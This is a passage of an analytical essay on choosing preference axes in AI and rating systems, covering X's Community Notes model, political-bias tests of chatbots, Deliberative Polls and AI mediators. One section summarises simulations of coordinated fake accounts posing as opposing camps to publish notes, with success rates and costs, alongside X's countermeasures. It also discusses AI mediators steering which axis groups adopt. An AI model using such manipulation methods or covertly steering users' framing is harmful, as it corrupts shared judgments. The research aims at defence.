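Notes that divide raters on the second axis are much less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the fifth with the least disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the fifth with the most. The minimum matters because notes that are divisive on the second axis attract fewer ratings, and notes with few ratings seldom qualify for publication. Without the minimum, the drop is proportionally larger, from 45.8% to 2.7%.

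Judging by the model's arithmetic, the missing axis does not seem to keep these notes from readers. If the two camps rating the one-sided note from the earlier table are people who trust institutions and people who don't, in equal numbers on the left and the right, then the left and the right each give it an average rating of 0.6. A model with only a political axis gives it an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0, the same two numbers it gives a dull note that every rater scores at 0.6.

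With a second axis, the two notes differ in the model, because the divisive one has a factor of 0.4 on that axis and the dull one has 0. But both still have an intercept of 0.2, so the rule publishes neither.

The real notes follow the same pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes that barely divide raters politically, the average intercept fell as second-axis disagreement grew, from 0.793 to 0.581 in the single-axis model and from 0.801 to 0.563 in the two-axis model. Switching to two axes would therefore not get these notes published under the present rule. Some of them may also be less helpful on their merits. But the single-axis model loses the information that a particular group of raters found them useful, and X would need that information if it wanted a different rule.

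### Agreement on both axes or on either

With two axes, X would have to decide what counts as bridging. The stricter option is to require agreement across both. Suppose 90% of the divisive note's raters trust institutions and like the note, while the other 10% do neither. Its average rating is 0.92, and its intercept in a model with only the political axis is 0.52, enough for publication. In a model with both axes, the raters' viewpoint accounts for the support, and the intercept is 0.2. Requiring agreement on both axes would stop such notes, but X would also publish even fewer notes about subjects like COVID vaccines, which divide people in both ways. The intercepts in the two real models are so close that such lopsided cases are probably not typical.

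The looser option is to accept agreement across either axis. This would admit notes that the left and right rate alike, even if people who trust institutions disagree with those who don't. But it would also admit notes that one party likes and the other rejects, as long as trust in institutions makes no difference. X now publishes 0.45% of the notes that split raters politically but not on the second axis. Publishing many more would defeat the system's purpose, which is to stop one political camp from deciding alone which notes appear.

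Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) faced a similar choice in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, when they looked for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both support. They first ranked each statement by its lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. When they also grouped people by traits such as age, gender and religiosity, low predicted agreement in one small group could exclude a statement that bridged the divide between Israelis and Palestinians. So they also accepted statements that did well under the Community Notes formula, even if those statements failed the first test.

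That looser approach made sense because the statements were only candidates. An AI model combined them into clearer ones, experts reviewed these, and the participants voted on the results. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the final statements. Community Notes has no final vote by a note's readers, so a mistake in selection does more harm.

### Reasons to keep one axis

The second factor improves predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, so X has less reason to worry about overfitting than it did. Computing power is not much of an obstacle either, since Andreou and Sirivianos fitted their full two-axis model in about three hours on one graphics processor.

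But the main test held out individual ratings rather than whole notes, so every note in the test also had ratings in the training data. Community Notes often has to judge a note within hours, when it has few ratings, and each extra factor is one more number to estimate from them. The problem is worse in small language communities. The median note in the main dataset had 37 ratings, compared with 19 for notes in Greek script and 15 for those in Korean. A designer could reasonably use two axes for heavily rated notes and one for the rest, although contributors might find that harder to understand.

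Simplicity is valuable in a system that depends on volunteers, and anyone can follow the rule "People who usually disagree both found this helpful." With a single axis, the designer's only arbitrary choice is which end to call positive, but with two axes the designer also has to decide how to orient them. Rotating both axes together leaves every predicted rating unchanged, but it can change the result of a rule that checks the axes one at a time. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn a note's factors from 0 and 0.4 into about 0.28 and 0.28, so a note that was neutral on one axis now divides raters on both.

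The one-axis rule also seems to have done some good. Bertani and colleagues compared Community Notes before and after the rule replaced majority voting. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, even among those who took part in both periods. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the sample of 160 notes was too small to rule out chance. The researchers also caution that other changes on the platform could explain the results.

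They found that negative interactions between contributors increased from 32% to 39% of the total, while the division into two opposing groups weakened. Contributors may have become more critical of poor notes, or they may have started to disagree about something other than party politics. A model with one factor would have difficulty distinguishing these two explanations.

### When an omission wrongs a minority

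A model's errors are often small and spread over many people, but in the bypass example they all fall on the same ten users. The model predicts the other 90 perfectly and gets nothing right about the one issue the ten care about. Calculating the error separately for each user would reveal this.

An uneven loss isn't always unjust. If the ten users only wanted a different typeface and could change it themselves, the developer could ignore their preference without wronging them. Ignoring a preference wrongs users when it is important to them, they have no practical way to avoid the system's decisions, and the developer could have found and fixed the problem with reasonable effort. Counting these users as moderates is even worse, because their supposed preference then helps justify a compromise they never asked for.

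It also matters how much other users would lose. The ten wheelchair users have an especially strong complaint because the other 90 don't care about access, so showing posts about access to those ten would take nothing from anyone unless space in the feed is scarce.

A minority can also lose out because it has too few raters. X published 7.76% of the notes written in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. The Greek notes mostly lacked raters, so a second axis would do little for them, but recruiting more Greek speakers would probably help.

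The complaint against Community Notes over the second axis is weaker than the wheelchair users' complaint. A published note appears to everyone who sees the post, so publishing more of the divisive notes would show them to more people who find them unhelpful. X could argue that a note should have broad support before it appears under someone else's post. But that argument applies only to notes that X knows to be divisive, and a model with one axis records a note that is divisive along the second axis as merely dull. Now that two factors predict ratings better than one, X should have to justify keeping a single axis for heavily rated notes to the people whose support that axis doesn't record.

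## Who chooses the axis

Black's theorem guarantees that the median outcome beats the alternatives on a given axis, but it doesn't determine which axis a developer should use. Different axes can have different median users, so whoever chooses the axis may also determine which outcome wins. X's developers made such a choice when they gave Community Notes a single factor, as did other AI developers when they decided to test their chatbots for political bias on a left-right scale.

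### Three users, three medians

Suppose three people share an assistant and disagree about how much detail and caution its answers should have. A wants neither, so A's ideal point (detail, caution) is (0, 0). B wants a lot of detail and little caution, (4, 1), and C wants the reverse, (1, 4). Each person likes an answer less the greater its straight-line distance from their ideal point.

| User | Detail (x) | Caution (y) | Caution minus detail (y − x) |
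|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 1 (user C) | 1 (user B) | 0 (user A) |

If the developer holds a vote on detail alone, C is the median user, and if the vote is on caution alone, B is. The last column applies if the developer limits the length of answers, so that detail and caution must add up to 5. The vote is then about the balance between them, A is the median user, and the winner is (2.5, 2.5). None of these three votes contains a majority cycle, and nobody gains by lying in them. Each user is the median on about a third of all the directions in which the developer could draw an axis.

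Being the median user doesn't guarantee a good result. A decides the balance in the third vote but has no say over the total, and ends up further from their ideal than B and C are from theirs. Separate votes on detail and caution lead to (1, 1), which would have been better for A, even though A is the median user in neither vote.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by taking the median on both axes, but the result still depends on how the axes are drawn. The medians for detail and caution give (1, 1). The developer could also describe each answer by its total (detail plus caution) and its balance (caution minus detail), which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The users' totals are 0, 5 and 5, so the median total is 5, and the median balance is 0. Converted back to detail and caution, these medians give (2.5, 2.5), although both descriptions contain the same information.

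Majority voting can't settle which answer is right. B and C prefer (2.5, 2.5) to (1, 1), A and B prefer (2.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 2.5), and A and C prefer (1, 1) to (2.5, 0.5), so each point loses to another. The average of the three ideal points, about (1.7, 1.7), is the same point whichever axes are used, but averaging gives users a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

### Why data cannot pick the axes

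The same freedom exists when a model infers its axes from ratings. For example, if a user has the weights (2, 1) and a response has the values (1, 0) on two factors, the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products to get 2. Turning the axes 45 degrees changes the weights to about (2.12, −0.71) and the values to about (0.71, −0.71), but the products still add up to 2. The total stays the same for every user and response, so more ratings would not favour one pair of axes over another. The usual penalty on large weights and values doesn't help either, because turning the axes doesn't change the overall size of a user's weights or a response's values.

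Researchers therefore need a convention for choosing the axes. In their two-axis model of Community Notes, Andreou and Sirivianos rotated the axes until the first pointed in the direction in which notes varied most. When they resampled the notes 400 times, that direction typically moved by only 0.14 degrees. This stability doesn't show that the direction matters most to raters, or that a publication rule should use it.

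The direction also depends on which notes people write. Notes on immigration divide raters at an angle of 2 degrees to the first axis, while notes on Ukraine divide them at 43 degrees. Suppose a collection contains only two kinds of note, equally divisive, one dividing raters at 0 degrees and the other at 45. Raising the share of the second kind from a fifth to four fifths would move the first axis, which is the direction of greatest variation, from 7 degrees to 38, even if no rater changed their mind.

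Someone then has to name the axes. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort notes into ten topics and looked at where each topic fell. The mostly English keywords matched only 21% of the notes. The second axis's name, "trust in institutions", is based on that sorting, and names can affect how reasonable a rule sounds. Many people would accept a rule that requires agreement between those who trust institutions and those who don't, but fewer might accept one that requires agreement between supporters and opponents of vaccines, even though both descriptions could fit much of the same data.

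### Designers, authors and busy raters

Using one factor leaves no axes to rotate, but the designer has to justify ignoring the others. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain X's choice of one factor in *Gaming Consensus*. They argue that with more dimensions, the algorithm might start looking for agreement between people who differ over writing style, tone or humour. Several of these researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in defending it. Their concern is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which disagreements deserve bridging, and designers can't make that judgement from ratings alone.

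Contributors influence the axis through the notes they write. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fell in their author's camp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If one camp writes more notes, raters will therefore see more notes that suit that camp.

The most active raters may have even more influence. The top 1% of raters supply 23% of all ratings, and the top 10% supply 62%. The model minimises its total error over ratings, so someone who has rated 1,000 notes adds 100 times as many terms to that total as someone who has rated ten. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that a small core of raters may be shaping the axes, but they did not test whether that core's views differ from other raters'. X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note whose score then falls below a set level needs more ratings. This limits their influence, but most of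 the top 1% are still included in the recalculation.

### Coordinated accounts

Groups can also manipulate a one-axis system without moving the axis. Community Notes infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so a group of accounts could pretend to belong to opposing camps and then endorse the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested how well this might work in simulations, not on the live system, using public data from January 2025 that contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes.

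The researchers first checked whether 100 simulated accounts could acquire a wide range of apparent viewpoints. The accounts reached factors from about −0.4 to 0.4, a narrower range than that of real raters. For notes less than two weeks old, the researchers then estimated how many extra ratings each would need to pass the publication threshold of 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

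| Notes with an initial score below | Using viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Using viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half of notes) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's abstract gives 10.7%, but 7.0% is better supported because the simulated accounts reached only the narrower range. Neither range includes the worst notes. The main danger is that a small group could publish notes of middling quality, which the researchers estimate would cost about $30 each.

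These figures describe the core formula without X's other defences, such as its search for accounts that rate suspiciously alike. They also assume nobody else reacts, although a newly published note attracts more ratings and may lose its status. But the method of counting ratings was approximate, and an ideal attack might need fewer.

X has since added another check. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and blocks publication if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can choose which notes to rate, but not which ones X asks them about. The researchers estimate that an attack would need a hundred times as many accounts if X asked 1% of contributors about each note.

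Moulin's theorem shows that the median protects against exaggeration, but the median would not prevent this kind of manipulation. The theorem assumes that each person submits one report, and a coordinated group can submit many under different names.

### Riker and the power to change the subject

The political scientist William Riker thought that control over the dimensions of a debate was central to politics. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he argued that politicians who keep losing on one dimension can win by getting voters to judge the options on another. His best-known example is slavery in the United States. In Riker's account, opponents of the Democrats had lost for decades on economic questions, so they pressed the issue of slavery to split the Democratic majority, which helped Abraham Lincoln win in 1860. Riker concluded that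 an election result can't be taken as the will of the people, since a different choice of issues might have produced a different winner.

User B can do the same in the earlier example. If the assistant's answers are at (1, 1), B wants more detail, but A and C will vote against any increase in detail alone. If B instead proposes raising both detail and caution, to (2.5, 2.5), C will vote with B, and A will be outvoted.

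In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases and argued that the evidence for majority cycles in them was poor. The election data discussed earlier support Mackie's view that cycles are rare. But this only partly answers Riker, because the choice of axis can matter even without cycles. The votes on detail, on caution and on the balance between them each had a stable winner, but the median user was different in each vote.

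Other political scientists, notably Kenneth Shepsle, replied that institutions can make outcomes stable by settling one dimension at a time, as legislatures do when they divide work among committees. In the example, this procedure leads to (1, 1). Riker answered that the losers will then try to change the institution. Users of an AI system usually can't do that, because the developer sets the rules. The result may be very stable, but its stability reflects the developer's power more than what users want.

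I find... no reply denies that motives can be strategic, but a strategic proposal can still reveal something true.

C cares about caution, which didn't show in the vote on detail alone. B's proposal succeeded only because it appealed to a preference C already had. Slavery was also a real concern, whatever the politicians' motives for raising it, and the enslaved people it mattered to most had no vote. Changing the salient dimension is sometimes the only way to draw attention to a neglected concern, and the ten wheelchair users in the earlier news feed example would need someone to do it for them. The case against a developer's control of the axis is therefore strongest when nobody else can propose a different one.

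### Left and right in developers' own tests

AI developers have published tests of whether their chatbots favour one political side. Fortune (2025) linked the publicity around Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Political pressure may have drawn more attention to this dimension, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since Anthropic had been reporting on political bias in its models since February 2025.

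OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues. Each topic has five versions, which run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers on what OpenAI calls five axes of bias:

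- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI's evaluation measures five forms of bias, but its prompts vary along a single liberal–conservative scale. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models, and that charged liberal prompts affected answers more than charged conservative ones.

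Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two responses are similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Because the test scores each pair separately, a model can't pass by favouring the left on some topics and the right on others. But the percentage doesn't show which side a model favours when it fails.

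In 2026, journalists at the *Washington Post* asked chatbots more than two dozen political questions, requested 30-word answers and sorted them into left-wing, right-wing and mixed, according to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers and 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's contained only left-leaning arguments, while 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's presented both sides.

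These results don't contradict the developers' figures, because the models were newer and the tests measure different things, even though they all use the terms "left" and "right". A chatbot that writes equally good essays for either side on request may still give only one side's arguments in a 30-word answer.

All three could miss the same kinds of bias. Anthropic's test has two opposing positions per topic, so it doesn't represent someone whose view on healthcare matches neither party's. OpenAI uses party platforms, so it could easily overlook concerns that neither party has taken up. A chatbot could also treat the left and the right equally but dismiss anyone who distrusts official sources. Sometimes the evidence would justify that, but a left–right test can't show whether the chatbot is following the evidence or deferring to authority.

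Riker's point about salience also applies to the weight given to each topic. Anthropic acknowledges that it counted all pairs equally and that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance in public debate. Suppose a model is even-handed on 140 topics and one-sided on the other ten. It scores 93% with equal weights, but if those ten topics make up half of political conversations, weighting by share of conversation would give it 50%.

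Both developers focused on the United States. OpenAI says early results suggest its axes of bias are consistent across regions, but those results concern the forms bias takes. They do not show whether a liberal–conservative scale describes politics elsewhere. Partisan balance is sensible to measure for a company accused of favouring one US party, but a score of 95% on such a test is not evidence of fairness to everyone.

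### Does publishing the axis answer the objection?

Developers can fairly reply that they have to use some framing. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true political neutrality is impossible, partly because a moderate opinion is itself a political position, and that developers should aim for workable approximations. Someone has to choose a test's topics and scales before it can measure anything. Adding dimensions doesn't remove the need to choose, as the rotated medians show.

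Critics can at least examine a published axis. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can add a third position to each topic or change the weights. X published its code and ratings, which allowed Andreou and Sirivianos to find a second axis, and Selvam and colleagues to find a weakness and help fix it. This openness also helps attackers estimate where notes and raters fall on the axis, but Selvam and colleagues chose to preserve it and make attacks harder in other ways.

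This defence depends on the data staying available. X keeps only its latest, smaller release online, so nobody can now repeat the full two-axis analysis with the public data. Publication also does little for users if the developer is not required to respond to what critics find.

### Rival axes and a say for users

A developer who names an axis should also disclose who chose the number of dimensions, which items people rated, how much the busiest raters contributed and what evidence supports the name. If the model has several factors, the developer should also state the convention that fixed their direction.

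Developers should then report whether the result changes under reasonable alternatives. Anthropic did something similar by comparing graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgement of even-handedness on 92% of individual pairs. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Changing the topics, their weights or the opposing positions would test the choice of axis more directly than changing the grader, which is only one part of the method. The choice matters little in practice if the results hardly change, but if they change a lot, as in the three-user example, the developer should have to defend the axis on its merits.

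Users can also help decide what counts as fair. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choosing the answer with the highest level of approval shared by all sides. An answer with 60% approval from each of two sides would be chosen over one with 80% from one side and 40% from the other.

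But someone still has to choose how to divide users into sides. Suppose 60% of each party's supporters trust health agencies, and an answer about vaccines satisfies everyone who trusts the agencies and nobody else. Approval looks balanced by party, at 60% in each, but it is 100% among people who trust the agencies and 0% among those who don't. Reporting approval under both groupings would reveal this split, but only if someone had asked users about trust.

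Users should therefore have a say before the developer chooses the groups. The developer could ask a random sample of users, in their own words, which disagreements matter to them, and commit to reporting results for each one that enough people mention. Random sampling would limit the influence of the most active users and of coordinated groups. Requiring a minimum number of mentions could again exclude small minorities, but adding a breakdown to a report takes much less work than redesigning a system, so the developer can set the minimum low.

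## Reaching a shared axis through deliberation

Asking users which disagreements matter to them may produce a long list of possible axes. Some political theorists hope that discussion can narrow the list to one. If people talk about a question until they see it in the same terms, nobody has to infer an axis from their ratings or choose one for them. Experiments with groups of citizens give this idea some support, mainly on questions that had received little public attention. There is much less evidence that an AI mediator could do this, and a mediator that can help people find a shared axis could also steer them toward a particular one.

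### From a dimension to a peak

List breaks reaching meta-agreement into three steps. Participants agree on what dimension the question is about, agree on where each option lies along it, and then each choose a peak and rank the other options accordingly. In List and colleagues' energy example, people first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, then learn where coal, gas and wind lie between cheap and clean, and finally decide how much more they would pay for cleaner power. Black's theorem then applies, no matter how much they disagree about what to build.

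List treats choosing the dimension as a question about values, placing options on it as often a question of fact, and choosing a peak as a matter of rationality. He expects agreement on values to be the hardest to reach.

However, even a rational person who accepts the dimension and the order of the options may rank them in a way that doesn't fit the axis. Suppose people score each option out of 10 for cheapness and cleanliness. Coal gets 10 and 0, gas 3 and 3, and wind 0 and 10. Someone who weights both qualities equally gives coal a total of 10, gas 6 and wind 10, and so ranks gas, the middle option, last. If gas scored 6 on both, the same person would rank it first. A shared dimension therefore produces single-peaked rankings only if the options in the middle are good enough compromises.

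### What happened in nine Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of people and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in randomly assigned small groups and question panels of competing experts. Moderators try not to steer them towards any option or towards consensus. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

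The study covered nine polls and 13 issues. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, and the others concerned the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut. Participants ranked three to five options on each issue. The researchers compared the share who fitted the best axis before the weekend with the share who fitted the best axis afterwards.

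These shares are not directly comparable between issues, because the guaranteed minimum falls as the number of options grows. With k options and no ties, 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit any given axis. By symmetry, each ranking fits the same fraction of all possible axes, so the average axis fits 2^(k−1)/k! of the participants and the best axis fits at least that share. For four options, which most of these issues had, the minimum is 33%. The researchers also rescaled the scores, with 0 as the minimum and 100 as a perfect fit.

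| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average fit before and after | Rescaled fit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% and 63% | 23 and 44 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% and 42% | 14 and 29 |
| High | 3 | 75% and 74% | 27 and 25 |

Participants' first choices became more concentrated for only four of the 13 issues, so converging on the same answer does not explain why their preferences became more single-peaked.

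The researchers suggest that fit did not rise on the prominent issues because people had already discussed them enough to share an axis. The unscaled figures seem to support this, but on the rescaled ones fit still had plenty of room to rise. Another possible explanation, which Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues mention in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, is that poor public debate can leave people too entrenched to change their views in one weekend.

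The prominent issues also had only three options each, which makes the measure crude. With three options, a strict ranking fits an axis unless it puts the middle option last, so the middle of the best axis is whichever option the fewest people rank last. Before the Australian poll, that option was a president elected by the public. Afterwards it was a president appointed by parliament, which 209 people ranked first, up from 69. The participants may have changed their minds about the options without changing how they understood the question.

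In the Texas poll for the utility SWEPCO, 149 of 232 participants had a single first choice among the energy policies before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. The share of all participants who fitted the best axis rose from 41% to 56%. But if everyone who fitted had a single first choice, the share fell from 63% to 58% among people with a first choice. The weekend may have helped people form preferences without giving those preferences a more widely shared structure. By the same calculation, the share still rose on six of the ten less prominent issues, with the largest rise, from 57% to 82%, on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue.

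Farrar and colleagues provide the best evidence that discussion caused the change on revenue-sharing. They randomly assigned half of the New Haven groups to discuss it first, while the other half discussed expanding the local airport. By the midpoint, the fit on revenue-sharing had risen by 21 percentage points among people who had discussed it and by 7 points among the rest. The rest then discussed it in the second half, and their fit rose by another 21 points. Discussion had little effect on the fit for the airport issue. The local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times.

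All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so none of this shows deliberation removing a majority cycle. The discussions did considerably change what majorities wanted, since the winner changed on eight of the issues.

### Did participants share a dimension?

Meta-agreement is a plausible explanation for the better fit on revenue-sharing, because the best axis ran from full local control, through voluntary sharing and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. But a better fit does not prove that people had reached meta-agreement. The organisers had worded the options as matters of degree, so the axis came largely from their wording.

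The Texas results are harder to interpret. In two of the polls, the best axis ran from new fossil-fuel plants, through wind and solar power and conservation, to buying electricity from elsewhere. The two end options may be there only because many people disliked them, since a single-peaked ranking can place the option at either end last. The order is hard to read as a scale from cheap to clean.

People can also fit an axis by copying politicians. If the leaders of each party have preferences that lie on one axis, supporters who adopt their rankings will fit it too, even if they have never thought about what it means. List and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but offer evidence that copying was not the whole explanation. On all ten issues for which they could measure knowledge, the fit rose more among participants who ended the weekend better informed. The average rise was 15 percentage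 points for this group and 5 points for the rest.

This is good evidence against thoughtless copying, but it doesn't rule out all copying. In New Haven, the knowledge questions covered facts such as the region's population and rate of job growth. People who pay enough attention to learn such facts are also more likely to learn which experts and politicians support which option. A more direct test would ask participants to describe the main disagreement in their own words and place the options along it before ranking them.

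### Is meta-agreement a reasonable demand?

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that deliberation may make preferences more single-peaked, but object to the idea that it should do so through meta-agreement. They think meta-agreement is more demanding than its supporters realise and at odds with the variety of people's outlooks.

Reaching a shared axis implicitly requires the group to agree on two opposing values. If everyone thought only cleanliness mattered and agreed on the facts, they would all rank the options identically. To leave room for disagreement, the group needs a second value, such as low cost, and every option that does better on one value must do worse on the other.

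Preferences over real options often break this condition. Suppose the energy choices include insulating homes, which is cheaper than coal and cleaner than wind. A person who cares about cost ranks them insulation, coal, gas, wind, and a person who cares about the environment ranks them insulation, wind, gas, coal. Coal and wind must be at the ends of any axis that fits both people, because each is someone's last choice. If insulation is next to coal, gas lies between insulation and wind, but the second person prefers wind to gas. If insulation is next to wind, gas lies between insulation and coal, but the first person prefers coal to gas. No axis fits them both, although they agree on the facts, on which values are at stake and on the best option.

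Placing the options on the axis is also difficult. Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political disputes are about which policy will achieve a goal everyone shares. People who agree that a policy should be productive may disagree about which policies are, and so order the options differently.

Substantive agreement, meaning agreement on the ranking itself, can therefore be easier to reach than meta-agreement. Different kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning different things by it. They could work together on quotas without settling what equality is, which meta-agreement would require.

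Ottonelli and Porello think this would do harm. Political arguments are often about what words such as "equality" and "sustainability" mean, and a group that fixes one meaning excludes people who use the word differently. Setting two values against each other can also make a disagreement more hostile than necessary, and it treats everyone in the middle as compromising between the two, even if they have a distinct view.

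On List's account, someone seems irrational if they accept the dimension and where the options fall on it after discussion, but their ranking still isn't single-peaked. The critics' most practical objection is that such a ranking may be the first sign that group members meant different things by the same word, because a group often can't discover this until its members rank the options.

These objections are strongest against complete meta-agreement, which the Deliberative Polls did not produce. After the New Haven discussions, 80% of participants fitted the revenue-sharing axis, which doesn't require everyone to use words in the same way. The danger is that organisers will assume the other 20% are confused. Some may be, but others may have noticed something that the axis leaves out, as the person who favours insulation and then wind has.

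In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) report computer simulations in which deliberation tended to bring participants closer to single-plateaued preferences, which resemble single-peaked ones but allow ties for first place. They argue that single-plateaued preferences are the relevant kind when people can be indifferent between options, as many of the Texas participants seem to have been. They also argue that the reasons for thinking meta-agreement can lead to single-peaked preferences do not carry over to single-plateaued ones.

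When the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, however, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them, whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement. A simulation can't show how stubborn real people are, but it gives organisers a reason to measure the structure of preferences after a discussion instead of assuming it has improved.

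### AI mediators and artificial participants

A weekend with moderators and expert panels is expensive, and some researchers have tried using AI to help more people deliberate. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes a process in which a language model writes a statement for a group, the participants rate it, and the model revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

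Flechtner objects that these ratings don't show how the common ground was reached. The participants may have considered each other's views, or the model may have found wording that nobody minded. For example, supporters of coal and wind could both approve of a statement that energy policy should balance cost and the environment, without either group changing its ranking or its view of what the choice is about. Conversely, people who share an axis may still be too far apart to endorse any common statement.

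Flechtner's own evidence comes from 1,980 runs with groups of five language-model agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In every run, the agents answered a survey twice, rating statements about the topic and ranking policies each time. In two-thirds of the runs, they also discussed the topic with each other. The main measure was the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how far each pair of participants agrees on the underlying considerations with how far that pair agrees on the policies. It is highest when the two levels of agreement match for every pair.

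The index measures a kind of meta-agreement, but not single-peakedness. For example, the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy form a majority cycle, and the rank correlation between any two of them is −0.5. If three people hold these rankings, and their ratings of the considerations also have a correlation of −0.5 for every pair of people, the index is at its maximum even though no axis fits all three. A developer who relied on the index could mistake a cycle for disagreement along a shared axis. Since the agents also ranked policies, researchers could use the same data to calculate how many agents' rankings fit a common axis.

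When the prompt explained the norms of good deliberation, the index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. It rose most on a local question about a bridge and fell on contested topics such as healthcare reform. The agents began with about a third of the humans' diversity of views, and discussion moved them slightly further apart, whereas it brought the humans closer together.

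Giving the agents distinct personalities based on real survey answers made them more diverse than the humans, but it did not improve the index in a pilot with 60 discussions. These results are a good reason not to replace a panel of users with artificial ones. They are much weaker evidence about how well a model could mediate between people, because then the people supply the views and do the reasoning.

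Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, also studies discussions between AI agents that represent members of the Swiss parliament, and tests whether the agents' joint statements cover a wider range of views within a party than the party's official communications do. Covering more views is worthwhile, but a statement could cover every view in a party without showing whether those views lie on one axis.

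### An axis people endorse or one they are led to

A mediator influences which axis a group uses even when it favours no option. If it summarises a discussion about energy as a choice between cost and the environment, someone worried about local jobs has to change the subject to be heard. Riker described politicians who won by changing the dimension of a debate, and an AI mediator could change it unintentionally in thousands of conversations at once.

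The left–right axis is a likely default because it is familiar, but Gudiño-Rosero gives some reason to be wary of it. In an experiment during Brazil's 2022 election, volunteers chose between policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that everyone always prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. This shows that a person's political side is a poor substitute for asking about the policies. It doesn't rule out a left–right axis, because the rule is cruder than a model with such an axis.

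Organisers can test for steering by randomly assigning groups to different mediators. They need to compare the axes across groups as well as check that fit rises within each, because each group may have learned a different axis. Suppose two groups of 50 people rank coal, gas and wind. In the first, 25 people rank coal last and 25 rank wind last, so everyone fits an axis with gas in the middle. In the second, 25 rank gas last and 25 rank wind last, so everyone fits an axis with coal in the middle. But the best single axis for all 100 people fits only 75 of them. If larger groups showed the same pattern, the organisers would have good evidence that the mediators had influenced the axis.

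Finding the same axis in every group would be reassuring only if the mediators really differed. In Flechtner's study, groups that mixed models from several companies were only modestly more diverse than groups that used one, and had about half the diversity of the human assemblies. Two AI mediators could easily suggest the same framing because they learned from similar text. The comparison should therefore include human moderators and groups with no mediator.

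An axis that a mediator proposed can become the participants' own if they would keep it after seeing the alternatives. People often recognise a good description of their disagreement only when someone else offers it. A mediator could show them two or three ways of framing the question, including any that a participant suggested, and tell them whether the choice of framing would change which option wins. The participants could then accept one, combine several or decide that no single axis is adequate. Preferably, they would do this in private so that nobody feels pressure to go along with the group.

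Their endorsement covers only the people who took part. In Australia, researchers also questioned 227 people who had done the first interview but had not attended the weekend, and a new national sample of 3,439. In both groups, the best axis was still the one from before the weekend, and the option of an elected president was still the Condorcet winner. A developer who applied a user panel's axis to everyone would be imposing it on people who had never discussed it, so the developer would need to check separately how well it fits them.

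## Ways to keep several dimensions, and what they cost

People who discuss a question at length may still conclude that no single dimension captures their disagreement. Developers have several ways to keep more than one dimension, but each has a drawback, such as ignoring how strongly people feel, giving random answers or requiring many more comparisons from each person. They can avoid the problem when a decision doesn't require users to share the same outcome.

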